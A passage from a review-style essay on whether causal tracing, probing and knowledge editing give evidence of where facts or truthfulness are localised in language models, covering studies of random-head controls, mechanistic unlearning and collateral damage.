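Datta and colleagues found, though, that choosing a layer by tracing did better than choosing at random. Their own method did slightly better than tracing, raising the overall score for GPT-2 XL by about 2% on average. It calculates how the losses on the old and new answers would each change with a layer's weights, and picks the layer where these two gradients align most strongly. Their method raised accuracy on paraphrased questions by 9 to 22 points compared with random layers, although the random baseline averaged only three layers. Tracing can therefore give some information about which layers suit a model, while giving little about which layer suits a particular fact.

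How well tracing matches editing also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. In LLaDA, the correlation between tracing scores and editing success across layers was 0.98. In Dream, it was 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where tracing scores had dropped. Gradient attribution and ablation gave similar results to tracing in both models, so the mismatch is probably not due to a flaw specific to tracing.

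The traced location of a single fact may not even be stable. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layers 16, 12 and 20 for three phrasings of the question. This is only an illustration with a few prompts, but an engineer who edits a single layer would have to choose among those three. Tracing is still used. *Moir* (2026), for example, uses it to choose six adjacent layers to edit in each of six models, and reports that the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning.

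### The best edit at random heads

Hase and colleagues compared whole layers of a network. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested a much narrower claim, that 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca 7B encode truthfulness.

They chose the heads with an existing method, inference-time intervention. For each head, it trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell true answers from false ones using the head's output. It selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, then adds to each head's output the average difference between its activations on true and false answers.

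Wang and Veitch tested the localisation claim by applying this edit to 16 random sets of 16 heads. The chosen heads scored much higher on truthfulness multiplied by informativeness (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), so the claim passed this control. But the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the edit. Where a probe does badly, the difference in activations between true and false answers may also be too noisy to make a good edit, so the random heads could have scored lower because they received poor edits.

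A fair comparison gives every location the best edit available there. Wang and Veitch computed one by training, using pairs of truthful and untruthful answers to the same question. The training objective raises the probability of the truthful answer relative to the untruthful one, up to a set margin. In each layer, the edit adds this vector to the residual stream:

edit = (a · o) × Wb

Here o is the joined output of all the heads in the layer, W is the output projection, and a and b are learned. The product a · o sets the strength of the edit, and Wb sets its direction. Wang and Veitch confined the edit to certain heads by forcing b to be zero for all the others.

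The optimal edit at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as editing every head. Optimal edits at random heads often worked just as well, even though the same random heads had failed with the earlier edit, so the success at the chosen heads is not strong evidence that they encode truthfulness. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these single-head edits worked as well as editing every head, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe.

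Ablation studies use random locations to measure how much damage any removal causes, while editing studies use them to measure how well the behaviour can be controlled from places that nobody selected for it. If edits at random locations work as well as edits at the chosen site, their success there is no reason to prefer that site.

Location still matters to some extent, since the other 19 single heads fell short, but not in the way the probes predicted. The edit is also only partly local. In the formula, only b is confined to the chosen heads, so the strength of an edit to one head can depend on information from all 32 heads in its layer. The experiment therefore tests where an edit writes more than where it reads. It also covers only one behaviour in one fairly old model.

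Wang and Veitch conclude that localisation "clearly fails" in this case. That goes further than the evidence, because a model could represent truthfulness in a few heads and still be steerable from many others. The chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers. Wang and Veitch allow that these heads may have a special role in representing knowledge rather than generating text. Their safer conclusion is that editing can't show whether truthfulness is localised.

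The blog version of *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* adds that the standard of proof depends on the purpose. If the goal is only to change the behaviour, a successful edit is itself proof that editing that location works. But anyone who wants to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads needs to show that truthfulness is located only in those heads, or at least that they are necessary for it.

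Research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, supports the same conclusion. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a controlled experiment in which changing randomly selected regions removed knowledge as effectively as changing the regions that localisation had identified.

### Edits that last and generalise

The strongest reply to these results is that they rest on too narrow a measure of success. An edit can change the answer to one prompt but leave the old fact intact, so a different prompt can still elicit it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) argues that causal tracing tends to find the components that turn a fact into an answer, and that edits should instead target the earlier MLP layers that look the fact up.

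They tested this in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. One task was to change which sport the model says each of 16 or 64 athletes plays. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal states, took the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest, and fine-tuned only those layers. For comparison, they fine-tuned components chosen by causal tracing, components chosen at random, random MLP layers, all MLP layers, and the whole model. The lookup, tracing and random sets had the same number of trainable parameters.

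Edits to the lookup layers carried over much better to a new format. On multiple-choice questions about the athletes, models with these edits gave the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The retraining recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

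On a broader set of facts, edits to the lookup layers again generalised best to multiple-choice questions and caused slightly fewer errors on similar facts. But when the task was to change the sport of every athlete who plays a given sport, such as basketball, edits to most locations worked about equally well.

Guo and colleagues also report that probes found less trace of the old sport after edits to the lookup layers. This is weaker evidence than the multiple-choice and retraining results, because Guo and colleagues had used probes to choose those layers. An edit to the layers where probes begin to detect the sport is likely to affect what probes detect afterwards.

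These results provide some of the evidence about location that a successful edit alone doesn't, because edits of equal size elsewhere in the model did worse. They don't contradict Hase and colleagues' findings on causal tracing. Guo and colleagues also found that, in many cases, edits guided by causal tracing were no better than updating the whole model. The results don't directly conflict with Wang and Veitch either, who didn't test whether their edits survived retraining.

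The advantage could also come from the position of the lookup layers. They come before the layers that extract the answer, so an edit there can influence everything that later layers compute, whatever the format of the question. Random MLP layers may come too late to do this. A stricter control would edit MLP layers at a similar depth that play no part in the lookup, although there may be few of them if the lookup occupies most of that range.

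Collateral damage needs a similar control. If editing one site changes the target fact and spares similar facts, while equally effective edits elsewhere damage them, the site is somewhat specific to that fact. But the damage also depends on how the model organises its knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. With all three algorithms tested, models that separated the unwanted knowledge more cleanly from the rest balanced forgetting and retaining better. Low collateral damage may therefore mean that a site keeps a fact separate from other facts, but the fact could also be stored elsewhere.

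An edit can also do better on one measure and worse on another. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared layers chosen by causal tracing with the last three layers of Gemma 3. The traced layers scored higher on the harder of two tests of generalisation (75.0 against 70.9) but lower on the harder of two tests of whether the edit left other knowledge unchanged (17.4 against 19.8). The comparison didn't include random layers, so it can't show whether tracing found a good site or the last layers are a bad one.

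Researchers could test the argument directly in a model where they already know where a fact is stored. They can't rely on another localisation method to tell them, because two methods can agree and both be wrong. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for unlearning, avoids this problem by fixing where a model will store certain knowledge before the model is trained on the data.

In such a model, a researcher could compute the best edit at the known location and at other matched locations, then test how well each edit carries over to new question formats, leaves similar facts unchanged and survives retraining. If edits at the known location did no better, even a lasting and precise edit would be poor evidence of where a fact is stored. If they did clearly better, a similar advantage in an ordinary model would be stronger evidence, provided that ordinary training stores knowledge in a comparable way.
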